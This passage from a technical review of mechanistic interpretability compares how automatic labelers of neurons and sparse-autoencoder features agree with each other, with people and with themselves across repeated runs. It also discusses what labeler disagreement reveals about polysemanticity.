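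The reverse also occurs, as with one of Dalal and colleagues' neurons. The table gives the labels for three of their neurons. For each label, the first percentage is the share of its images that activated the neuron, and the percentage in brackets is the share of images for other labels that did.

| Neuron | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | night table: 90% (57%) | dresser: 95% (66%) | bedroom: 98% (63%) |
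| 18 | slope: 92% (70%) | dining: 93% (74%) | outdoor scenery: 92% (74%) |
| 48 | road: 100% (74%) | bedroom: 9% (60%) | urban street scene: 99% (55%) |

The labels for neuron 3 name two pieces of furniture and a room. They would predict similar activations in ordinary photographs of homes, because night tables and dressers are usually in bedrooms. They would predict different activations for a catalog picture of a night table on a white background.

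Two labels can both pass a test without making the same predictions. Neuron 18 has one label about slopes and another about people dining. Few images of slopes show people dining, but both labels exceed the study's 80% threshold for confirming a label. The neuron also activates on at least 70% of the other images, so a great many labels would come close to the threshold. For neuron 48, two labels describe streets and the third is wrong. All three methods produced a confirmed label for only four neurons, and the three labels were not the same for any of them.

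### Sorting features into categories

Agreement tends to be higher when evaluators assign features to a short list of categories. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to study how language models infer patterns in unrelated events. Two experts looked at each feature's activating tokens and some examples in context, then chose from 17 categories, such as "causal reasoning", "temporal markers" and "company identifiers". Features with no well-supported interpretation remained uncategorized. The experts agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert settled the remaining cases.

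These label comparisons probably overstate how often independent experts would agree, because both experts had seen categories suggested by GPT-4o. Kappa corrects for the matches expected if the experts' choices were unrelated, but it cannot correct for a suggestion that influenced both. Two experts who each accepted the suggestion for a random 90% of the features would agree on at least 81% of them, even with no other basis for agreement. A test in which only one expert, or neither, saw the suggestions would show how much of the 84.2% agreement depends on them.

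The choice of features can raise agreement too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared a language model with a rule that uses three thresholds to decide whether a feature is semantic. Both used the same lists of tokens, and their agreement ranged from substantial to near-perfect. But the sample contained only features that passed all three thresholds or failed all three. It left out features that passed one or two, on which a second evaluator would be most likely to disagree with the rule. Agreement that a feature is semantic also doesn't establish what the feature means.

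### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed labels from the comparison altogether. They argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can distinguish the examples that activate it from those that don't, whether or not anyone can put the pattern into words. Their method, intruder detection, works as follows:

1. It divides the feature's activations into ten levels and draws four activating examples, each 32 tokens long, from one randomly chosen level.
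2. It adds an intruder, an example that activates other features but not this one.
3. It highlights the activating tokens in the four examples, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. A person or a language model picks the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct answers over many such sets, and guessing would give 20%.

The study covered 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. The human evaluators, who were Paulo and Belrose themselves, found the intruder 65% of the time on average. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. (A variant in which the intruder activates the feature at a different level is relevant to polysemanticity.)

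Paulo and Belrose then correlated the scores that different evaluators gave to the same features. On a set of 40 features, the correlation between the two people was 0.87. This figure is rough because each person saw only three to five sets per feature, and with four sets a score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Across the 56 features, the correlation with human scores was 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.64 and found the intruder only 27% of the time.

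The four larger models agreed more closely with each other, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91, than with the people. The models may share habits that people lack, but the difference could also come from noise in the human scores, which were based on 10 to 20 sets per feature, compared with 100 for the models. For a feature with a true score of 65%, the typical sampling error is about 12 percentage points with 15 sets and 5 points with 100. The people also mostly scored higher than Claude. A consistent difference like this lowers the agreement between their actual scores but not the correlation.

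The study also tested an embedding-based method that requires less compute. It measures whether each example, activating or non-activating, lies closer to examples of its own kind than to examples of the other kind. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for the language model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this gap, since with 56 features the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.25 to 0.66 and 0.74 to 0.90. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small embedding model responds to the general context and gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

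The task and the attention to individual tokens seem to matter at least as much to agreement with people as the type of evaluator. Claude performed the same task as the people, while the embedding method performed a different one. Detection scores, which also come from a language model, had a correlation of only 0.50 with the human scores, while fuzzing, which uses marked tokens, reached 0.69. These results therefore don't show that language models always agree with people better than embeddings do.

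All of these correlations compare scores, so they show that people and capable models largely agree about which features have a recognizable pattern, but not that they would describe the pattern in the same way. For feature 62551, one person might reject an intruder because it does not mention Redbubble and another because it is not about selling, and both would get the same score.

### Ranking five labelers

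*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of five labeling methods: Linear Explanations (limited to one concept per neuron), CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, DnD and MAIA. Each method named the same 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. INVERT picks the class name or broader category that best separates a neuron's strong activations from its weak ones. DnD has language models describe the images that activate the neuron most strongly. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test its ideas.

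Crowd workers marked which images showed the concept in each label. The score was the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations, so it didn't depend only on the images that activated the neuron most strongly. Rating every image would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers reduced this to $0.72 by choosing 90 images per label, mostly ones likely to have a large effect on the correlation, and correcting for that choice.

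Rater errors are a serious problem when a concept is rare. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a single worker would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept was present. With a starting probability of 1%, two positive ratings raise it to

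(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

so even two workers who agree are more likely to be wrong than right. In a second version of the analysis, the starting probability for each image came from SigLIP, which also serves as the automatic simulator.

Averaged over both classifiers and both versions, Linear Explanations scored 0.195, CLIP-Dissect 0.160, MAIA 0.125, INVERT 0.122 and DnD 0.120. The ranking was close to that of the automatic SigLIP test. For the vision transformer, the five methods came in the same order in the automatic test and both versions of the human test. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation was 0.90 with SigLIP's starting probabilities and 0.70 with the uniform 1%. With the uniform 1%, DnD rose from fourth place to second, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was smaller than the margin of error.

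The uniform version is the better check because SigLIP's estimates directly influence the other version. But a rank correlation over five methods is imprecise, and the researchers had chosen these five for their high scores on the automatic test. The result supports using that test to choose between methods based on their average performance. It does not show that people and SigLIP would prefer the same label for a given neuron, or that any two methods gave similar labels. The researchers note that the methods built on language models varied more in quality from one neuron to the next, which an average ranking does not show.

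### No comparison of all three families

No published study appears to compare embedding-based, contrastive and language-model labelers feature by feature and report how often their labels agree. The closest is *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024), which tested CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, MILAN and the contrastive method FALCON on the same neurons of ResNet-18, an image classifier. MILAN, which was trained on human captions, is at best a forerunner of current language-model labelers.

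Kopf and colleagues compared labeling methods by generating images from each label and calculating the chance that such an image activates the neuron more strongly than an ordinary one. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored well across layers, while FALCON and MILAN often scored close to the 0.5 expected from random labels. MILAN tended to produce vague labels such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into test images. FALCON's low scores may partly reflect the choice of 50 random neurons per layer, since most features do not meet FALCON's original conditions.

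The study discusses specific labels for only four neurons. For neuron 221, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT gave the same concept, which scored well. For two other neurons, these two methods gave labels that described visually similar things. For neuron 260, all four methods gave very different labels, and images for the FALCON and MILAN labels often activated the neuron no more than ordinary images did. These cases suggest that agreement may accompany good labels and that disagreement may reflect the failure of particular methods, but four illustrative examples are not enough to establish either pattern.

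More recent studies leave the same gap. Bouanani and colleagues ran embedding-based and contrastive methods on the same features, but used their vision-language model only to propose candidates for those methods to choose from. Van der Ben and colleagues gave two language models the same ten passages for each feature, but compared the labels' scores rather than the labels themselves. Researchers therefore don't know how often the three families normally disagree, so they can't judge whether disagreement in a single case is unusual.

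## How much disagreement comes from sampling and wording alone?

Two runs of the same labeler on the same feature can produce different labels and scores. A difference between two labelers means little unless it is larger than the difference between runs of a single labeler. The fullest measurements come from van der Ben and colleagues, who in July 2026 varied one part of a labeling and scoring procedure at a time and recorded how much each feature's scores changed.

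### One change at a time

The study used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. In the basic procedure, Gemini Flash wrote a label from the ten passages with the highest activations and then acted as the scorer. Four experiments each changed one thing:

- Text corpus: the passages came from the Pile (a mixed collection that also supplied the SAEs' training text), C4 (general web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
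- Draw: the ten passages were one of five random selections from the feature's 100 strongest.
- Labeler model: GPT-4o-mini wrote a second label from the same ten passages.
- Paraphrase: Gemini Flash reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

Each label received simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Average scores can stay the same while individual features change places, so the study relies mainly on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

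ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's scores across runs.

Suppose three features score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 in one run and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the next. Each feature's two scores have a variance of 0.02, so σ²_within is 0.02. The features' averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.09. Noise accounts for 0.01 of that (half of 0.02, because each average combines two scores), which leaves 0.08 for σ²_between. The ICC is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80.

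Suppose the second run produces the same three scores but in the order 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The run's average is unchanged, but every feature now averages 0.5 and the ICC drops to −1. An ICC estimate can fall below zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features.

### New passages matter more than new wording

Van der Ben and colleagues generally treat an ICC of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor. The table shows their results for simulation and detection.

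| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Labeler model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label had little effect on either score. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which could have hidden some of the effect, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar values of 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. Changing the labeler model had a moderate effect on simulation scores. A new draw removed almost all consistency between runs, even with the same labeler, scorer and corpus.

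Purity behaved much like simulation across draws. The ICC for fuzzing was at most 0.35 in every experiment, including the one with paraphrases. But a low ICC does not always mean that scores changed much. Detection scores in the draw experiment were mostly close to 0.6, so a change of 0.05 was enough to reorder many features.

A fifth experiment compared three SAE designs. Across the five experiments, the draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE design accounted for only 2 to 3%.

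### Do the same features come out on top?

Researchers often select the highest-scoring features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the top of the ranking stayed the same. For two lists of k features, they divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. They then calculated lift by dividing this ratio by k / (2N − k), which is roughly the ratio expected if both lists were random selections from N features. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as expected by chance. If two top-ten lists from 250 features share four features, the first ratio is 4/16, the chance value is 10/490, and the lift is about 12.

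Simulation scores on Pythia gave roughly that result when the labeler model changed. With paraphrases, about seven of the top ten features stayed the same on Pythia and about nine on Apertus. With a new draw, the lift was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so two lists shared less than one feature on average.

Top-ten lists can overlap little even when the ICC is good. Detection scores from the two labeler models had an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia, but their top-ten lists shared only about one feature. Ties probably contribute, because the published detection scores are in steps of 0.05 and many features have the same score. The overlap estimate is also imprecise, and its confidence interval includes the overlap expected by chance.

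The average simulation scores on Pythia in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The averages on Apertus followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If the selections were independent for each of the roughly 240 features, chance differences should nearly cancel out and leave an error of only about 0.02 in each average. Something common to all features in a draw seems to have moved the scores, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list.

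Such a shift lowers the type of ICC that the study used for draws. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this type invalid and misleading when runs differ systematically. A rough correction, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The shift therefore explains the negative values but not the poor reliability. A shift that affects all features equally also cannot change their ranking, so it does not explain why the overlap was no better than chance.

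Some of the remaining noise may come from the scoring. The paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation based on 10 to 20 numbers would have a typical sampling error of 0.2 to 0.3.

### Similar labels, different scores

Feature 13746 in the Pythia SAE is an example of this instability. The table lists its five labels, shortened.

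| Draw | Label | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sections of academic papers | −0.316 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Formal or technical documents, including paper abstracts | 0.401 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Technical questions or discussions, often from forums | 0.707 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Formal or technical documents, such as academic papers | 0.451 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Technical discussions, problem-solving or academic content | −0.155 | 0.65 |

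The labels have an average cosine similarity of 0.883, and all of them concern formal or technical writing. Yet their simulation scores range from clearly negative to high enough that they would normally count as strong support for a label. A negative score means that the predicted activations tend to be high when the actual activations are low.

A similarity of 0.883 indicates less agreement than it seems to, because the embedding model in this study gives high values to almost any pair of labels. For one Apertus feature, labels about headings, passive constructions and assembly code had an average similarity of 0.814. Some of the variation for feature 13746 could therefore come from real differences between the labels, such as one mentioning academic papers and another mentioning forum discussions.

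Feature 2208 is a clearer case. Three of its five draws have identical published labels, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those draws were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, not from changes in the label.

If nearly all the test passages contain algebra, a label about algebra leads to similar predictions for all of them. The correlation then depends on small differences in activation strength that the label does not describe, and in a small sample these can raise or lower it by chance. Two runs that gave similar labels may therefore have given different scores, so the scores need to be checked separately.

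Stable scores do not imply similar labels either. Across the four corpora, Apertus feature 63699 received labels about headings, physical descriptions, attributed statements and assembly code, yet its simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82.

### When a new corpus changes the answer

Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret than low reliability across draws, because a feature may behave differently in different kinds of text. Pythia feature 7223 received labels about bacteria, diseases and infections from three corpora, and a label about computer viruses from GitHub code. These labels may all be correct if the feature responds to infection in a broad sense and only one kind appears in each corpus.

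Specialization is a less likely explanation for the poor reliability between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to sampling noise, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations because changing the corpus also changes the passages. Repeated draws within each corpus would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for sampling noise.

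### Other repeat-run studies

Other repeat-run studies mostly report averages. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard labeling and scoring test five times on the same 1,000 features in each of four SAEs. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.002 to 0.003 between runs. This is precise enough to compare whole SAEs, but the scores of single features could vary much more. If their scores varied independently with a standard deviation between 0.06 and 0.1, the average over 1,000 features would be just as steady.

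*SAEExplainer* retrained its labeler with four random seeds and tested it on the same 100 features each time. The average score on an input-based test stayed between 75 and 79, but this does not show how often a feature kept its label. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a single run of each configuration and lists this as a limitation.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how stable the labels are. They made 100 new collections of images by sampling with replacement from the original collection, keeping the size the same. Each new collection repeated some images and left out about 37% of the original ones. They ran the labeler on every collection and counted how often each label appeared.

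On neurons from ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from information about where in the image a neuron activates. CLIP-Dissect's large word list may also make its labels less stable, because it offers more near-synonyms to switch between. However, CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding", so the more stable labels were not always more complete.

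Yan and colleagues also combine the most frequent labels into a set that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label, assuming that one concept in the list fits the neuron better than every other by a fixed margin. A neuron with two equally important meanings would violate that assumption.

### A labeler's disagreement with itself

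Suppose a labeling method outputs "spider" for a feature in 60% of runs and "spider web" in the other 40%. Two of its runs will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. A second method with the same probabilities would differ from the first just as often. Disagreement between two methods is therefore evidence of a difference between them only if it exceeds the disagreement between repeated runs of each method.

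Van der Ben and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their figures for label similarity allow a rough version of it.

| Labels compared | Average cosine similarity, Pythia | Average cosine similarity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one label | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Same labeler, different draws | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Different labelers, same passages | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Same labeler, different corpora | 0.840 | 0.824 |

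Subtracting each value from 1 gives a distance. On both models, two draws from the same labeler produced labels about three quarters as far apart as labels from two different labelers that read the same passages. Rewording alone produced between a third and two fifths of that distance. A researcher who saw only the two labelers' outputs could easily attribute their difference to the models, even though resampling alone often produces a difference that large.

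These proportions are rough because embedding distance only approximates difference in meaning, the experiments covered slightly different sets of features, and GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer labels. Both labelers are also language models that work from examples, so the figures can't serve as a baseline for comparing embedding-based, contrastive and language-model labelers.

The main results on scores are also limited to one layer in each model, two labelers, four corpora, five draws and at most 267 features per condition. No experiment reran the same labeler on the same passages, which would have isolated the randomness in the language model's output. Gemini Flash was the only scorer, and another might give different results. In *C²R* (2026), scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, but those two models are closely related and may make similar mistakes.

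## Does disagreement reveal a polysemantic feature?

If two labelers differ by more than repeated runs of either one do, the feature may be polysemantic, with each labeler describing a different meaning. A short calculation shows how this can happen, and how two labelers can also agree completely about a feature with two meanings.

### When an average hides a second meaning

Suppose a feature responds to two unrelated concepts. A fraction s of its activating examples have the embedding A = (1, 0), and the rest have B = (0, 1). The word list contains a name for each concept and a generic name halfway between them, at (0.707, 0.707). A labeler that averages embeddings, as SemanticLens does, gets the vector (s, 1 − s) and picks the name with the highest dot product.

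| Share s | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the generic name | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.707 | generic |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.707 | generic |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.707 | A |

The generic name always scores 0.707, so A scores higher only when its share is above about 71%. Now add a language-model labeler that is given only the strongest examples. If these all belong to A, it returns A whatever the share. At s = 0.70 the two labelers disagree, and a researcher might correctly suspect a second meaning. At s = 0.80 they agree on A, although a fifth of the examples concern something else. FALCON could miss B too, because it averages each word's score over all the images.

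Showing the language model random examples would help only if there were enough of them. With s = 0.80, five random examples would all belong to A about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). With 40 examples, this would almost never happen. But if the second meaning were rarer, with s = 0.95, all 40 examples would still belong to A 13% of the time.

Disagreement of this kind is also poor evidence that the two concepts are unrelated. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of c, the generic name scores √((1 + c)/2) and A scores s + (1 − s)c. A therefore scores higher when its share s is above 0.71 for c = 0, 0.73 for c = 0.5 and 0.74 for c = 0.8. A feature for dogs and trombones would produce nearly the same pattern as a feature for dogs and wolves, with one labeler giving "dog" and the other something broader, although the broader name might be more informative for the dogs and wolves.

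### Five labels for every feature

A labeler can look for several meanings directly by sorting the examples before naming them. *NeuronScope* describes a neuron's strong examples as a mixture of K groups, where K can be 1, and seeks a separate explanation for each group. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, introduced a method that always uses five groups:

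1. PRISM runs texts of 512 tokens through the model and averages the feature's activation over each text. It takes 1,000 texts, spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
2. It converts the texts to embeddings and sorts them into five clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points.
3. For each cluster, it shows a language model the 20 texts with the highest average activation, with the most strongly activating tokens in brackets. The model summarizes what the texts share.
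4. It converts the five labels to embeddings and averages the cosine similarities of the ten possible pairs. A low average, which Kopf and colleagues call the polysemanticity score, indicates a more polysemantic feature.

One example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, as well as indefinite articles. These concepts are different but may be related, since "a" and "three" both come before a noun and indicate how many.

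The score cannot settle such cases because it measures how varied the labels are. Suppose a feature has two unrelated meanings, and four of the five clusters belong to one of them. If labels for the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9 and labels for different meanings 0.3, the six matching pairs and four mismatched pairs give an average score of 0.66. A feature for one broad concept might have five labels with a similarity of 0.6 for every pair. Its score would be 0.60, so it would look more polysemantic than the feature with two unrelated meanings.

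To test the labels themselves, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each label. They then calculated the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a text drawn from a set of 1,000 random texts. The table gives the average results. The comparison labels are GPT-4's original labels for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-based labels for the other models.

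| Features | Comparison label | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

In the last column, PRISM gets five attempts and the other method gets one. The best of five meaningless labels, each tested independently on ten texts, would score about 0.61 on average. Both neuron results are above that level, and both SAE results are below it. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features. Part of the gap may come from the printed formula, which gives no credit for ties and so could penalize features that are zero on most texts.

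Even the 0.85 does not show that the neurons have several meanings, because a neuron with one meaning would also have a high best score and a lower average if one of its five labels were right and the others described accidental groupings. Two dissimilar labels that both score well for the same neuron would be better evidence, but the averages do not show how often that happens. Kopf and colleagues found that adding clusters raised the best label's score but lowered the average, because the extra clusters broke up coherent patterns. They acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters may not capture all the concepts or the most important ones.

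In PRISM's human check, seven people wrote labels for the five clusters of each of eight features and rated how similar the labels were in meaning, from 0 to 1. Their ratings generally followed PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, a person's rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. For an SAE feature from Gemma Scope, both were high, and all the labels referred to time. Because the participants worked from clusters that PRISM had already formed, the check shows that PRISM's scores are similar to people's judgments of how varied the labels are, but not that the clusters correspond to separate meanings.

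### Choosing between metrics that disagree

PRISM's score is one of several measures of polysemanticity or interpretability, and these measures often disagree. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proposes a way to test them when nobody knows a model's true concepts.

Their argument starts from an idealized model in which the true concepts are known. Each concept has a direction, and a network's internal state is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The polysemanticity of an SAE with m features is

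P = (1/m) Σ (1 − max c²)

where c is the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and a concept's direction, and the maximum is over all the concepts. A feature aligned with one concept contributes 0 to the sum. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Training can favor such mixtures. Suppose an SAE has only two features for three concepts i, j and k. It can drop concept i and represent the other two separately, or it can merge i and j into one feature. When both features may be active at once, merging gives the smaller error if

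P(i and j) > P(j without i)

For example, suppose i is "doctor" and j is "hospital". If 6% of texts mention both and 4% mention a hospital without a doctor, merging the two concepts is better than dropping "doctor". The strongest examples of the merged feature would contain both concepts, so two labelers could easily agree on a label such as "medical care". The feature is polysemantic by the formula because it combines two of the model's concepts, but a reader would probably call it one broad topic.

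More generally, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the minimum number of active features or the minimum reconstruction error, and can raise them. They use this result to test metrics. If one SAE uses no more active features than another and has no more reconstruction error, a good metric should rate it as at least as polysemantic. V is the share of such pairs that the metric puts in the opposite order. The ideal value is 0, and a random metric would get about 0.5.

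They applied the test to existing SAEs for Gemma, using nine metrics from a public benchmark. On one SAE design, AutoInterp, in which a language model labels features and then tests the labels, did worst, with V = 0.89. Sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can detect a known concept, did best at 0.35. A metric of how concepts split between features scored 0.44, and three others were close to 0.5. On a second SAE design, every metric except the splitting one went in the wrong direction.

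This is a reason not to treat high label scores as proof that each of an SAE's features has a single meaning. It is weaker evidence that AutoInterp measures the opposite of what it should. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity that any SAE of a given type could achieve within a budget, and actual SAEs may be far from it. A better-trained or wider SAE could have fewer active features, a smaller error and purer features than another SAE, and an accurate metric would then fail the test on that pair. Mencattini and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition, not a full validation. The test also rates whole SAEs, so it cannot show whether one disputed feature has two meanings.

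### Does a feature's meaning change with its strength?

A feature's second meaning may appear only among weaker activations, so a labeler that uses only the strongest examples would miss it. Paulo and Belrose examined this with a variant of their intruder test. All five examples activated the feature, but four came from one tenth of its activation range and the fifth, the intruder, came from a different tenth. Llama 3.1 70B had to pick out the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

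If a feature has a single meaning that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike and accuracy should stay near 20%. If the feature measures degree, such as how angry a text is, accuracy should rise with the distance between the two levels and be about the same whether the intruder is the strong example or the weak one.

Neither pattern appeared. Llama was right 51% of the time when four examples came from the highest level and the intruder from the lowest, but only about 13% of the time in the reverse case, worse than guessing. When the four examples came from low levels, it essentially never beat chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot both have one meaning and be simply on or off.

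The lopsided result suggests that weak examples are more varied than strong ones. A weak example stands out among four strong ones that share an obvious pattern. A strong example placed among four weak ones with little in common may look like the most typical of the group, so Llama avoids picking it. If the weak examples had shared a clear second meaning, the strong example should have stood out too. For most features, meaning seems to become looser as activations weaken, although some features could have two distinct meanings that don't show up in an average.

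Some weak activations are meaningful. In the ordinary intruder test, the most interpretable features had accuracies above 75% even at the lower activation levels, while people averaged 78% across all features at the highest levels. An embedding-based version of the test across levels gave results close to chance except at the highest level. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the levels differ mostly in their activating tokens and that the surrounding text is similar.

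Weak activations have a looser meaning, which could explain why sampling the whole range sometimes produces a vaguer label, as it did for the food feature, even when no second concept exists. A central issue in recent work on neurons is also whether these looser activations count as extra meanings.

### The cat, the car and the V shape

For years the standard evidence for polysemanticity was a few striking neurons. Anthropic (2023) cited one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Two labelers could easily give such a neuron different names, and a reader would naturally conclude that both were partly right.

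Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started OpenAI's neuron-labeling project and had previously accepted the standard view. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the essay, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a sharp V shape that opens outward. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it.

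This example shows how one broad concept differs from several unrelated meanings. If the neuron had separate meanings for cats and cars, a car with a rounded front should activate it and a flame should not. If it responds to the V shape, the reverse should hold. The labels "cat" and "car" would then both be wrong, although each fits many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly. The disagreement would reflect a shared property that neither label describes.

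Other neurons have no single property that all their examples share. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In this process, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization, each new meaning is close to an earlier one, but the first and last can look unrelated. A labeler that saw only examples of the first and last meanings would report two meanings, while a researcher who saw the examples in between might describe one meaning that had spread.

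DeepTech also describes an experiment in which Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. Neurons that had each detected curves at particular angles were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, rather than by random mixtures. This supports the idea that having fewer neurons produces broader concepts, but a result from one layer of one image model cannot show that networks never combine unrelated concepts.

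### One main job for most neurons

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. Cammarata's central estimate, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

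Separating the signs matters because a neuron's positive and negative activations push the model's internal state in opposite directions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector w to that state. If one labeler uses the highest activations and another uses the largest ones regardless of sign, they may describe different poles. The labels could then name two meanings even if each pole has only one. By the usual definition, a neuron with unrelated meanings at its two poles is still polysemantic, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of whole neurons have one meaning.

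The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the analysis includes. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so including weak activations reveals more related meanings. When Cammarata examined some samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

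An analysis tool can also create an apparent second meaning. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only earlier words. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat". Labelers that use only the preceding words have the same problem with the "say a capital" feature.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied such effects directly and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic label, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John.

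Password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated topics, so it is reasonable to report two meanings when labeling by inputs, but it is equally reasonable to report one when labeling by outputs. The figure of 1% or less describes what neurons add to the model's internal state, while the older observation of polysemanticity concerns the inputs that activate them. Many neurons could therefore activate on unrelated inputs even if the figure is correct.

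### How far the new evidence reaches

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for the great majority of their effect. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Most labelers would probably miss the rare mode and label the neuron "Colorado", so their agreement would hide the second meaning, as in the calculation with s = 0.80.

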